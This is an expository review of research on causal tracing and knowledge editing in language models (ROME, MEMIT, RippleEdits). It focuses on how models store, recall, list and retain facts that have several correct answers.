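They then subtracted the invalid set's score from the valid set's, which extends the logit difference from two answers to two sets. In Gemma-3-12B, they copied hidden states from a run with supportive text into a run with conflicting text. Copying one state from an early step in generating the answer raised the difference by 4.96, while copying the states at the retrieved text raised it by only 0.47.

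The sets in this study contain different wordings of one answer, but the formula works equally well for different answers. Dividing by $|Y|$ makes no difference to a trace, since the size of the set cancels when the experimenter subtracts one run from another:

$$s_{\text{restored}} - s_{\text{damaged}} = \log \frac{\mathbb{P}_{\text{restored}}[Y]}{\mathbb{P}_{\text{damaged}}[Y]}$$

For a single set, the log-mean ranks states in the same order as the sum, but it measures changes as ratios. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as a rise from 0.1 to 1, which can make a nearly useless state look important. Short wordings also tend to dominate the mean, because every extra token lowers the joint probability. A list that contains both "red" and "red or green" counts some of the same continuations twice.

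**Normalised effect.** Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect gives the fraction of the damage that a restoration repairs:

$$100 \times \frac{\mathbb{P}_{\text{restored}}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]}{\mathbb{P}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]}$$

This removes the ceiling, since a city that returns from nearly 0 to its clean probability of 0.05 now scores almost 100%. But the trace still ignores the other correct answers. In the apple example, state B scores 100% on red even though green and yellow are still at their damaged levels. The fraction also becomes erratic when the denominator is small. For this reason, Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, excluded facts with a clean probability below 0.1 from one of their comparisons. The same rule would exclude all twenty cities, even though their combined probability is well above 0.1.

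**Divergence from the clean run.** The last score compares entire probability distributions. With $P_{\text{cl}}$, $P_*$ and $P_{\text{pt}}$ for the clean, damaged and restored runs, Zhang and Nanda define the effect as

$$D_{KL}(P_{\text{cl}} \,\|\, P_*) - D_{KL}(P_{\text{cl}} \,\|\, P_{\text{pt}})$$

This measure needs no list of answers, which makes it attractive for commonsense questions. But it rewards matching the clean run even where the clean run is wrong. If the clean model gives some probability to blue apples, restoring that probability improves the score. Changes in the probability of "usually" or "a" also affect the score, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the measure tracks variation the experimenter may not care about. It also penalises moving probability from one right answer to another. State A restores far more of the answer set's probability than state B does, but it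 makes green too likely and leaves red too unlikely, so its lead shrinks to 0.05 (0.83 against 0.78).

The sum over the right answers seems the best measure when they are few and easy to list, preferably alongside a similar sum for plausible wrong answers. Otherwise, an experimenter can trace the model's True or False judgment of one candidate answer, or judge how similar whole texts are. Tracing a model while it writes a list of answers measures something different, because the earlier answers become part of the prompt.

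The choice of score can change a trace even when there is only one right answer. Zhang and Nanda traced facts through GPT-2 XL and added up the effects of restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token and at the middle subject tokens. When they corrupted the prompt by replacing the subject, the last token's total was 4.33 times the middle tokens' total measured by probability, but only 1.22 times measured by logit difference. When they used noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total under logit difference. The last subject token, where ROME makes its edits, therefore stands out partly because of how the effects are measured.

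### Weak traces and unsure models

A heat map can look dim because the model gave the traced answer a low probability. The model may have learned the answer poorly, or it may have learned several answers and divided its probability among them. Neither depends on how widely the model distributes the fact over its layers. A dim, blurred map therefore doesn't by itself show that a fact is stored in more places than one whose map has a single bright spot.

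Park and Jo had to address this confound when they compared ordinary language models, which generate text from left to right, with masked diffusion models. A masked diffusion model starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. They traced single-token facts through two pairs of similarly sized models: LLaMA-3-8B with the diffusion model LLaDA-8B, and Qwen2.5-7B with the diffusion model Dream-7B. All four showed the familiar early site at the last subject token, but it was weaker and more diffuse in the diffusion models.

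The diffusion models were also less confident than their partners. The correct answer had an average clean probability of 0.54 in LLaDA against 0.71 in LLaMA, and 0.45 in Dream against 0.49 in Qwen. To see whether confidence affects a trace, Park and Jo divided each model's facts into three equal groups by clean probability. In every model, the normalised effect peaked in the same place across groups, but the peak was higher in the most confident group than in the least confident one (52.6% against 33.6% in Dream, for example). The peak did not rise steadily with confidence, however, because the middle group had the lowest peak in LLaMA, Qwen and LLaDA.

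They then compared the models on facts with similar clean probabilities, in steps of 0.1. Three of the nine steps show the pattern, with peak normalised effects in percent:

| Clean probability of the answer | LLaMA | LLaDA | Qwen | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 71 | 21 | 84 | 34 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 76 | 19 | 66 | 41 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 86 | 49 | 93 | 67 |

At every step, the diffusion model had a lower peak than its partner. Park and Jo conclude that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions, and that lower confidence does not explain the difference. The matching makes their conclusion much more convincing than a comparison of averages would.

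In the LLaMA and Qwen columns, restoring the early site repaired most of the damage even when the models gave the right answer a probability of only 10% to 20%, though these groups are small (36 and 53 facts). So low confidence doesn't necessarily flatten a normalised trace in ordinary language models. If one-to-many facts still had flat normalised traces, low confidence alone would be a less likely explanation.

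Park and Jo compared kinds of model, but the same design could compare kinds of fact. It would be hard to decide which probability to match. Suppose a model gives Lyon a probability of 0.3 as a city in France, with nearly all the rest going to other French cities. Matching on the traced object would pair Lyon with a birthplace that also gets 0.3, but because the model's confidence is low. Matching on the answer set would pair it with a birthplace that gets a probability near 1. The second comparison better reflects the model's knowledge, but only if the experimenter also traces the set. Otherwise the ceiling on single answers would itself create a difference.

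A model can give the right answer a high probability without recalling the fact. It might guess a person's native language from their name, or call an apple red because red is a common colour word. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) examined CounterFact facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. It classed 510 samples as likely products of such shallow heuristics and 478 as likely exact recall. Both groups may also include random guesses, because the study's confidence test did not work with this dataset. Keeping only correct completions, as Meng and colleagues did, therefore still produces an average trace that mixes different processes.

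### Rewording the prompt moves the peak

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, different ways of asking for the fact should lead to the same place. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, a paper about a graphical tool for inspecting and editing models, tried this on GPT-2 XL. They used only prompts that the model completed as intended, with Paris or Seattle:

| Prompt | Layer where the trace peaks |
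|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |

The Eiffel Tower prompts are not quite paraphrases. The third can continue with "France", "Europe" or "the world" as well as "Paris", and the first with "the city" or "a park". Only the second requires a city. The model's top choice was Paris each time, but the probability left for other good continuations may have varied a lot, and tracing only Paris cannot show this. Some of the spread between layers 12 and 20 could come from comparing prompts that have different sets of good answers.

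That can't explain everything, because the two Space Needle prompts peak four layers apart even though both end in "downtown" and have few plausible answers other than Seattle. The word "downtown" may have helped here. "Seattle" was already among the ten tokens closest to the model's internal state at layers 2 and 3, which Benz and colleagues attribute to an early match between the two words.

These few examples come from a demonstration, and Benz and colleagues say that firm conclusions would need a deeper investigation. They also note that the peaks tended to fall in a similar region of the model. Reporting only the layer where the curve peaks probably exaggerates the disagreement, since a small change can move the peak of a broad, flat curve by several layers. Still, single-answer and many-answer questions nearly always need different wording, and wording alone seems able to move a peak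 by a few layers.

The result also depends on how the experimenter damages the prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared the usual method, adding noise, with swapping in a similar subject, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, on 145 pairs of factual prompts. With noise, restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token gave a clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL, two to five times as high as the peak with swapped subjects. They suspect that noise puts the model in a state unlike any that occurred in training, and they recommend swapping where possible.

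Swapping the subject has a drawback for one-to-many facts, because similar subjects often share answers. If "strawberry" replaces "apple", red is still a right answer. Red's probability may then stay high in the damaged run, so a trace of red would have almost nothing to restore, even if green and yellow had become very unlikely.

Restoring several layers at once also makes the peaks in a causal trace more pronounced. For windows of three to ten layers, Zhang and Nanda found peaks 1.40 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the same layers' separate effects. A high peak in such a trace therefore reflects the combined effect of a group of layers.

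### Does tracing find the best layer to edit?

Causal tracing has largely failed to show where to edit even facts with a single answer, as Peter Hase and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. If it also failed for a country's list of cities, the number of answers might not be the reason. Hase and colleagues took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly, traced each one, and used ROME to replace its object at nine layers. If tracing shows where an edit will work, edits should succeed best at the layers with the largest tracing effects for that fact.

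Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

One reason the gain is so small is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. However, the result also held when the team scored paraphrases and neighbouring facts, used GPT-2 XL, tested on zsRE, or tried other editing methods and other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all of these tests, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variance.

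The clearest positive relation appeared in a task designed to resemble tracing, in which fine-tuning trained the model to give the correct answer despite noise on the subject. Even in that task, tracing added only about 3%, and always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact while it processes a prompt, but that an edit at another layer may override that information because each layer adds to the same hidden state. This account is plausible, but they leave testing it to later work. They also caution that other forms of knowledge may behave differently, since their two datasets contain only short prompts about relations between entities.

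Later results are consistent with this. In one example from Benz and colleagues, causal tracing of Elon Musk's birthplace identified layer 7 of GPT-2 XL, while their software edits layer 17 by default. Editing either layer gave similar results.

Park and Jo ran a more systematic test, editing 500 CounterFact facts at a time with a version of MEMIT. In both LLaDA and Dream, edits worked best at the last subject token, where tracing had found the early site. The best layers overlapped with the traced ones but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose each model's layers by trying edits and measuring which succeeded.

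## How does a language model produce several answers to one question?

A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to give several answers one after another. To list three cities in China, it has to recall cities it associates with China and avoid repeating any it has already listed. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) studies how models combine these two tasks.

They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which have 32 layers each. They asked them for the cities of a country, the songs of an artist or the films of an actor, with prompts such as "List three cities from China:". The models always wrote the most probable next token, and a list counted as correct only if every answer exactly matched an entry in the data. The table gives the share of subjects for which the whole list was correct.

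| Relation | Subjects | Llama, three answers | Mistral, three answers | Llama, five answers | Mistral, five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities of a country | 168 | 72.8% | 70.2% | 55.1% | 52.1% |
| Songs of an artist | 2,077 | 13.3% | 10.6% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| Films of an actor | 8,790 | 14.1% | 9.1% | 7.4% | 5.3% |

The three-answer figures are averages over three wordings of the prompt. With the first wording alone, Llama scored 72.6%, 12.6% and 14.6%. The five-answer figures come from only that wording and slightly fewer subjects. Yan and Jia attribute the low scores for songs and films to obscure performers, outdated data and strict matching. For example, "Mission: Impossible" counts as wrong if the data contain only "Mission: Impossible - Fallout".

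When asked for ten cities in a country, Llama gave a fully correct list for 56 of 154 countries and Mistral for 45. Yan and Jia describe this as much worse performance, but a longer list gives a model more chances to make a mistake. A model that got each city right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would complete 73% of three-city lists, 59% of five-city lists and 35% of ten-city lists. Llama's scores were 73%, 55% and 36%, so its accuracy per city may hardly have changed with list length.

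The rest of the study uses only lists in which all three answers were correct. Each model had at least 100 of these for each relation.

### Two ways to avoid repetition

Yan and Jia considered two possible mechanisms. In the first, the model identifies the answers it has already given and uses this information to redirect its later attention heads, so that it promotes only a new answer. In the second, the model promotes all the answers every time and then suppresses those it has already given.

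Both mechanisms would produce Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou in turn, but Beijing's internal score should differ when the model is about to write its second city. Under the first mechanism, the score should stay low in every layer. Under the second, it should rise in some layers and fall in later ones.

To tell them apart, Yan and Jia used early decoding, which takes the model's last step, the conversion of a hidden state into token scores (logits), and applies it to the output of a single attention or MLP layer:

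$$\text{logits} = U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(z^{(l)})$$

Here $z^{(l)}$ is the output of attention or the MLP in layer $l$ at the last position of the prompt, and $U$ is the matrix that produces the scores. LayerNorm rescales every layer's output using the scale of the final hidden state. Because the final hidden state is a sum of these outputs, the decoded scores show how much each layer adds to or subtracts from a token's final score.

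The results favour the second mechanism. In the middle layers, attention mainly raised the score of the subject's own name. From the middle to the late layers, the MLPs raised the scores of all three answers, including any the model had already given. From about layer 28, attention gave the answers already given negative scores, and the MLPs also lowered their scores. Yan and Jia conclude that the models promote all possible answers and then suppress the ones they have given.

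The claim that the MLPs promote "all possible answers" goes further than the measurements. The study decoded only the subject and the three answers the model eventually wrote, so it does not show whether the MLPs also promote other correct answers, such as Shenzhen, or foreign cities, such as Tokyo. A positive score also doesn't prove promotion, because adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Decoding some wrong answers and some correct ones the model didn't write would settle both points.

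### Which earlier words matter

Early decoding shows what a layer contributes, but not which words in the prompt that contribution depends on. Yan and Jia introduced a method called Token Lens to identify those words for attention.

An attention head combines vectors from earlier positions, giving each position a weight. Token Lens keeps only the part of this sum that comes from a chosen set of tokens $t$, such as "Beijing":

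$$a_t^{(l)} = W_o^{(l)} \cdot \text{Concat}_i\left(\sum_{j \in t} p_j^{(l,i)}\, v_j^{(l,i)}\right)$$

For head $i$ in layer $l$, $p_j$ is the last position's attention weight on position $j$, and $v_j$ is that position's value vector. The matrix $W_o$ combines the heads' results into the layer's output. Decoding $a_t^{(l)}$ shows how attending to "Beijing" affects each city's score.

MLPs have no direct access to earlier positions, so for them Yan and Jia used attention knockout:

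1. Run the model normally and decode the MLP outputs at the last position.
2. Run it again with the attention weights from the last position to "Beijing" set to zero in every head and layer.
3. Subtract the second set of scores from the first.

A negative difference for Beijing means that the MLPs give it a lower score when information from the word "Beijing" is available. In the late layers, the study found negative differences for earlier answers. Knocking out attention to the subject showed that the MLPs use the subject to promote the answers and, in the late layers, to suppress the subject's own name, which would be a wrong answer.

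Access to the first answer also led the MLPs to give the second and third answers higher scores, though the subject had a larger effect. Yan and Jia suggest that the model reuses computations from the earlier step, when it had already promoted all the answers. A simpler possible explanation is that Beijing and Shanghai often appear together in text, so either name makes the other more likely. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

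Knockout can also change how the rest of the model behaves. When Yan and Jia blocked attention from the last position to itself, the late MLPs gave the answers higher scores than before, apparently to compensate for the missing information. A knockout difference can therefore include the model's response to the knockout as well as the normal effect of the blocked words.

### One list, step by step

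Both models answered the request for three Chinese cities with Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. The averaged results suggest the following sequence.

At step 1, the prompt ends with "1." and the list is empty. Attention brings information about China to the last position, and the MLPs promote all three cities. Late attention suppresses the word "China". In the final layers, attention from the last position to itself promotes all three cities again, Beijing the most. The model then writes "Beijing".

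At step 2, the prompt contains "1. Beijing 2." and the MLPs promote the same three cities, including Beijing. Late-layer attention to the word "Beijing" then lowers Beijing's score, and the MLPs lower it further, so Shanghai now has the highest score.

At step 3, the same process lowers both Beijing and Shanghai, which leaves Guangzhou. Invented scores show how the addition works:

| Step | Beijing | Shanghai | Guangzhou | Output |
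|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 | Beijing |
| 2 | 7 − 5 = 2 | 6 | 5 | Shanghai |
| 3 | 8 − 5 = 3 | 7 − 5 = 2 | 6 | Guangzhou |

The promotion scores grow from step to step because the MLPs' real scores for the answers did so too.

The table lists promotion and suppression separately, but the same components may do both. Yan and Jia classed an attention head as promoting a token if its score for that token was more than one standard deviation above the average for heads in the same layer, and as suppressing it if the score was more than one below. Heads that often promoted one of the four tokens (the subject and the three answers) also tended to suppress one, so they infer that recall and suppression may not be independent. This is weak evidence, because a head with large outputs will cross both thresholds more often than a head with small ones, whatever its function.

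### What a trace of the subject leaves out

Yan and Jia also ran causal tracing with the usual noise and restoration, but in separate experiments on two parts of the prompt. In one they added noise to the subject, and in the other to the previous answers. Each time they measured the probability of the next answer.

Restoring the most important component raised the answer's probability by around 0.55 or more after noise on the subject, and by around 0.55 after noise on the previous answers. So the model depends on the word "Beijing" about as much as on the word "China" to produce "Shanghai" at step 2.

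In the experiment that added noise to the subject, restoring MLP outputs helped most at the subject in early layers and at the last position in late layers. In the experiment that added noise to the previous answers, restoring MLP outputs helped most at those answers in early layers and again at the last position in late layers. Attention mattered at the last position in both experiments, in the middle layers when the noise was on the subject and in the middle and last layers when it was on the previous answers.

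A trace that damages only the subject would largely miss the site at the previous answers. "Beijing" is still intact in such a run, so restoring the states at its position repairs little. A conventional prompt such as "China contains the city of" would not help either, because the model is giving its first answer and has no earlier ones to suppress. To cover the whole process, an experimenter has to trace several steps of a list and damage the earlier answers as well as the subject. The set of correct answers also changes between steps, since Beijing is correct at step 1 but a repetition at step 2.

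Noise on "Beijing" could make Shanghai less likely for two reasons. The model might stop suppressing Beijing, which would then take probability from Shanghai, or it might lose a cue that helps it recall Shanghai. Tracing Beijing's probability alongside Shanghai's would help distinguish these explanations, because only the first would make Beijing more likely. Yan and Jia traced only the next answer.

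Restoring a state rarely raises a probability far above its clean value, so a gain of 0.55 implies that the models usually gave the next answer more than half of the probability. Most countries have many more than three cities, but these models concentrate their probability on one answer at a time, so the gain was not limited as it would be with twenty equally likely cities.

### How far the mechanism extends

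Meng and colleagues describe attention as copying the subject's properties to the end of the prompt. Yan and Jia found that attention delivers mostly the subject's name, while MLPs at the last position promote the answers. Attention also noticeably promoted the answers for cities, but hardly did so for songs and films.

These accounts may disagree less than they seem to. Early decoding detects only information that the final layer's matrix can already turn into the right word, so attention could be carrying information about an actor's films in another form that later MLPs convert. Yan and Jia acknowledge that they cannot easily tell where a model recalls knowledge from its weights and where it only amplifies what it has already recalled. Either way, all the answers depend on information from the subject, where ROME makes its edits.

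The study also decoded only the first token of each answer. This causes few problems for cities, but Llama's list of Meryl Streep's films begins with *The Devil Wears Prada* and *The Iron Lady*. If the model suppresses "The" to avoid repeating the first film, it also suppresses the start of the second. The first token's score therefore can't show which of these films the model is promoting or suppressing.

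Yan and Jia kept only correct lists, so their result for films describes about one actor in seven for Llama and one in eleven for Mistral. When a model repeats itself or invents a film, either promotion or suppression may have failed, and they leave such errors to future work. They repeated the analysis with five answers and found the same patterns, though only films gave both models more than 100 correct lists. All the answers were named entities. Models may handle an open-ended question, such as what people eat, differently, because it is unclear whether "rice" and "boiled rice" are the same answer.

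Later work supports parts of this picture, but on other tasks. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) also studies attention heads that lower the score of a repeated name, in models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters. In one of its tasks, the prompt states the capitals of two countries and then returns to the first country. The right answer is a capital already in the text, so suppressing every earlier name would be a mistake.

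Models can repeat a name when the sentence requires it. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) tested twelve models with up to 7 billion parameters on sentences that call for a repeated item and on control sentences. The models generally repeated the item when the sentence called for it and never did so in the controls. Suppression must therefore depend on context, or other parts of the model must be able to override it. In both studies the relevant names are already in the prompt, so neither tests whether a model recalls a whole answer set from its weights before suppressing part of it.

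### Post-training and the missing answers

A model acquires most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict large amounts of text. In post-training, developers train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. This can change how the model divides its probability among correct answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) argues that post-training often concentrates the probability on one dominant answer, the mode.

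One cause is the way that reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, rewards answers. In a typical setup, the model receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. If the reference for "Name a city in France" is only Paris, the average reward is highest when the model always answers Paris. If the reference accepts the whole answer set $O$, the average reward is the answer-set probability:

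$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_{o \in O} \mathbb{P}[o] = \mathbb{P}[O]$$

A model that always names Paris then gets the same reward as one that varies its answer among twenty French cities, so the reward does not encourage keeping the other nineteen likely.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on DDXPlus, a dataset that pairs each patient description with a set of plausible diagnoses. They trained one version to give a single diagnosis and another to give three different ones, with a reward for each one in the patient's set. They collected 30 diagnoses per patient from each version, as 30 separate answers from the first and ten lists of three from the second. The single-answer version produced about 4 distinct diagnoses on average, and the multi-answer version about 8.

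This comparison shows that the reward affects the variety of answers, but it doesn't show how much variety the model had before post-training. Puri and colleagues rely mainly on earlier studies for evidence that reinforcement learning narrows the range of a model's outputs. Diagnosing a patient also differs from naming a city in France, because Paris and Lyon are both correct answers, while a patient may have only one of the plausible conditions.

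If post-training concentrates probability in this way, next-token probabilities are a poor guide to which answers a model knows. Suppose a model gives Paris a probability of 0.97 as a city in France, Lyon 0.02 and Marseille 0.005. Lyon's probability may be low only because training taught the model to give Paris first, and the model may still name Lyon when asked for a second city. Adding up the probabilities of the correct answers doesn't solve the problem, because Paris makes up nearly all of the total and a trace of the set would look almost the same as a trace of Paris. Puri and colleagues sampled complete answers and did not measure next-token probabilities, so this conclusion is an inference from their results.

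The results from Llama and Mistral, both post-trained models, support the same conclusion. At step 1, the MLPs were already raising the scores of the second and third answers, although the models wrote only the first. A model can therefore raise an answer's score internally without writing that answer at that step.

Asking a model for a list can bring out answers it would rarely give first, but it isn't a reliable test of knowledge. Puri and colleagues' single-answer model scored 0.62 for correct diagnoses when sampled three separate times and 0.67 when asked for three diagnoses at once. A second single-answer model, also trained to state its confidence, fell from 0.65 to 0.49 when asked for a list instead. The versions trained to give several answers scored 0.79 and 0.77, so a short or faulty list may reflect a lack of training in making lists as much as a lack of knowledge.

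## What happens to the other correct answers when one answer is edited?

When an edit gives a model a new answer to a question, its other answers can stay, become less likely or disappear. They should disappear if the question has only one correct answer, but not if several are correct at once. Retention is the share of the other correct answers that the model still accepts or produces after an edit. The equations behind ROME and MEMIT suggest that retention may be low, but few experiments have measured it directly.

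### Replacing an answer or adding one

A request to edit a fact can mean three different things:

| Request | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the only answer: the Eiffel Tower moves to Rome | Paris | Rome |
| Replace one of several: the Roman Empire was in Africa, not Europe | Europe, Asia | Africa, Asia |
| Add an answer: Prince has another sibling | Tyka Nelson | Tyka Nelson, Nicholas Carminowe |

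ROME treats all three alike. It computes its key from the subject, and its loss includes the new object but not the old one. A request to replace Europe with Africa therefore produces the same update as a request to add Africa to the list. MEMIT's requests also omit the old object.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, distinguish two kinds of edit. A modification changes a fact the model already encodes, and an injection adds a fact it lacks. An injection supplies the missing object if the relation allows only one per subject, as with a date of birth, and adds an object to the existing set if the relation allows several, as with siblings or occupations.

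By this definition, the same request can be a modification for one model and an injection for another. Adding the fact that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami is a modification for a model that places him at Paris Saint-Germain, but an injection for a model with no information about his team. Knowing that a relation is one-to-many also doesn't determine whether an edit should keep the old answer. Someone who takes a second job keeps the first occupation, while someone who changes careers does not, but the new triple is the same in both cases.

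Researchers have interpreted the same example differently. Cohen and colleagues add a sibling for Prince and expect his existing siblings to remain. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026), which uses their benchmark, describes replacing Prince's sibling with a new person, so a question about the sibling's profession should return the new sibling's profession.

Systems that store edits outside the model have to make the same choice. *HyperPatch* (2026) gives an example in which the club Ciudad de Murcia switches from football to basketball. A knowledge graph that only appends the new triple keeps both sports, so a question about the capital of the country where the club's sport began can still get the old answer, London. *Consistency-Aware Parameter-Preserving Knowledge Editing Framework for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2025) instead gives the current edit precedence by default for its subject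 and relation. That rule handles the club correctly, but it would hide Tyka Nelson if applied to Prince's siblings.

*COMPKE* (2025), a benchmark of complex questions, avoids the ambiguity as Wei and colleagues do, by writing an edit as a change from one set of objects to another. In one of its examples, the answer is Los Angeles, the only location in both of two sets of filming locations. If an edit to either set accidentally removed Los Angeles, the intersection would be empty, even if the new location were correct.

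### How much probability is left?

Suppose someone uses ROME to add white to the colours a model gives for an apple, and the search stops when the probability of white reaches 95%. The table uses the invented clean probabilities from the earlier tracing example, with 0.02 of the remaining 0.10 assigned to white.

| Next word | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.02 | 0.950 |
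| Red | 0.40 | 0.020 |
| Green | 0.30 | 0.015 |
| Yellow | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| Anything else | 0.08 | 0.004 |

The total probability of the three original colours falls from 0.90 to about 0.046. Adding up the probabilities of all the correct answers, including white, would hide this loss, because that total rises from 0.92 to 0.996 and makes the edit look like an improvement.

To divide the remaining 5%, the table assumes for illustration that every other probability shrinks by the same factor, about 20. This would happen if the edit raised only white's score before the softmax. ROME instead replaces a whole vector in a middle layer, which can change any of the scores through its effect on later layers. Red might keep nearly all of the 5% while green and yellow drop to almost zero.

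Under proportional shrinkage, the model has not forgotten the other colours. If someone sampled answers and discarded every "white", red would make up 41% of the rest, the same as if they had done this before the edit. If the edit had damaged the model's recall of apple colours, more of the remaining answers would be wrong. *Neighboring Perturbations of Knowledge Editing on Large Language Models* (2024) raises the concern that after an answer is added, the model may forget the original correct answers and may start to give false ones.

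If the other correct answers have a low probability after an edit, this can therefore mean that the new answer has displaced them or that the edit has erased them. To tell these apart, a test has to exclude the new answer and check what the model outputs instead.

### What RippleEdits found

RippleEdits, a benchmark by Cohen and colleagues, has six criteria for evaluating how an edit affects related facts. One of them, Preservation, applies only to one-to-many relations and requires that adding an object leave the subject's other objects unaffected. A typical query is for an award that a person has received "which is not" the newly added one.

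The benchmark takes its facts from Wikidata and divides the edits into three subsets. The first contains 2,000 facts that Wikidata editors had recently added or changed, which the models presumably had not seen in training. The second contains 1,000 facts about randomly chosen subjects, and the third contains 1,000 facts about popular ones. In the second and third subsets, Cohen and colleagues replaced each fact's true object with a false one of the same type.

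They tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, an editor that trains small networks to turn a fine-tuning gradient into a targeted change. They also tried in-context editing, which leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". They counted only successful edits and only queries that the model had answered correctly before the edit, so a wrong answer afterwards means the model's answer changed.

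The Preservation scores for two of the combinations, in percent, are:

| Facts | MEMIT on GPT-2 XL | In-context editing on GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Recent | 100 | 100 |
| Random | 20.0 | 100 |
| Popular | 100 | 100 |

MEMIT's score of 20.0 suggests a severe loss of other answers, but the same editor and model lost none on the other two subsets. Cohen and colleagues suggest that models retain knowledge about popular subjects more easily. Popularity can't be the whole explanation, because the subjects of the recent facts averaged only 190 page views a day, much closer to the random subjects' 68 than to the popular subjects' 7,377. The perfect scores for in-context editing show that a model can pass the test, though GPT-3 is about a hundred times larger than GPT-2 XL and answered a different selection of queries.

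Part of the swing between 20 and 100 may come from small samples. RippleEdits has roughly 19 to 27 queries per edit, but on average only about one query for every two edits tests Preservation. For GPT-2 XL on random facts, 689 edits and a third of the queries passed the filters. If Preservation queries passed at the average rate, only about 90 of them were used.

The scoring is also lenient, because a response passes if it contains any one of the remaining correct objects. If a person has five other awards, a response that names one of them passes, even if the model can no longer produce the other four. A score of 100 therefore means only that every response contained at least one other correct answer, not that the model retained all of them.

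The random and popular subsets are also ambiguous about whether an edit replaces an object or adds one. Cohen and colleagues describe these edits as modifications but describe the Preservation queries as if each edit had added an object. It is unclear whether the model should still give the object the edit was supposed to replace.

Later studies may leave out Preservation. *The Anatomy of an Edit*, for example, reports four other RippleEdits measures on the popular subset. The omission is understandable because edited models can already score 100 on Preservation, but it means the reported results don't measure retention. The other criteria can also involve questions with several answers, and Zhang and colleagues point out that RippleEdits does not explicitly control how many correct answers each queried subject and relation has.

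### Two edits with the same key

Someone might add several new answers to a model one at a time. Suppose the first edit adds Lyon as a city in France and the second adds Marseille. Both edits have the subject France, so they use the same key $k$.

Let $u = C^{-1}k$ and $q = u^T k$, and let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the values for Lyon and Marseille. After the first ROME edit, the matrix is

$$W_1 = W + \frac{v_1 - Wk}{q}\,u^T, \qquad W_1k = v_1$$

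The second edit starts from $W_1$ and changes the output for $k$ from $v_1$ to $v_2$:

$$W_2 = W_1 + \frac{v_2 - v_1}{q}\,u^T = W + \frac{v_2 - Wk}{q}\,u^T$$

The value for Lyon cancels out, so $W_2$ is exactly the matrix that ROME would have produced from the original weights with $k$ and $v_2$ alone.

$v_2$ could still contain some information about Lyon, because ROME searches for $v_2$ on a model that already has the first edit. But the search targets a probability of about 95% for Marseille, which leaves at most about 5% for Lyon on the edited prompt.

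With both requests in one batch, MEMIT would aim for the midpoint between the two targets, but it would not quite get there because it also tries to preserve the old memories. For $n$ requests with the same key and an average target $\bar{m}$, the output of a single edited layer becomes

$$\hat{W}k = W_0k + \frac{nq}{1+nq}\,(\bar{m} - W_0k), \qquad q = k^T C_0^{-1}k$$

As $n$ grows, the output moves closer to the average, but each individual target has less influence on what that average is.

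In the following made-up example, the average produces neither of the requested answers. The entries are the scores that each vector would lead to before the softmax:

| Vector | Lyon | Marseille | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target for Lyon | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Target for Marseille | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Average of the two | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Each target vector gives its own city a probability of 98%. Their average gives Paris 58% and the two new cities 21% each, so the model still answers Paris. If Paris had a score of 2 instead of 6, Lyon and Marseille would get 49% each, which is what the user wanted. The example assumes that averaging the vectors also averages the scores, but the layers after an edit are nonlinear, so the real result is harder to predict.

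Two edits can share a key without conflicting. The original output for France helps the model recall the capital, the language and much else, so one vector can support many answers. In principle, an editor could find a vector that changes both the capital and the language. But ROME's targets for two answers to the same question contradict each other, because no vector can give both Lyon and Marseille a probability of 95% after the same prompt.

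### Later edits disturb earlier ones

*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested several edits to the same subject. The edits concern different relations, such as a person's team and citizenship, so their targets need not contradict each other. Any interference must then have another cause, such as the key the edits share.

The first experiment used MEMIT to edit GPT-J, keeping the total number of edits fixed and varying the number per subject from one to three. Efficacy and generalization fell as the number per subject rose. Locality (whether unrelated facts stay unchanged) and perplexity (how well the model predicts ordinary text) stayed about the same, so a user who checked only these would have missed the problem.

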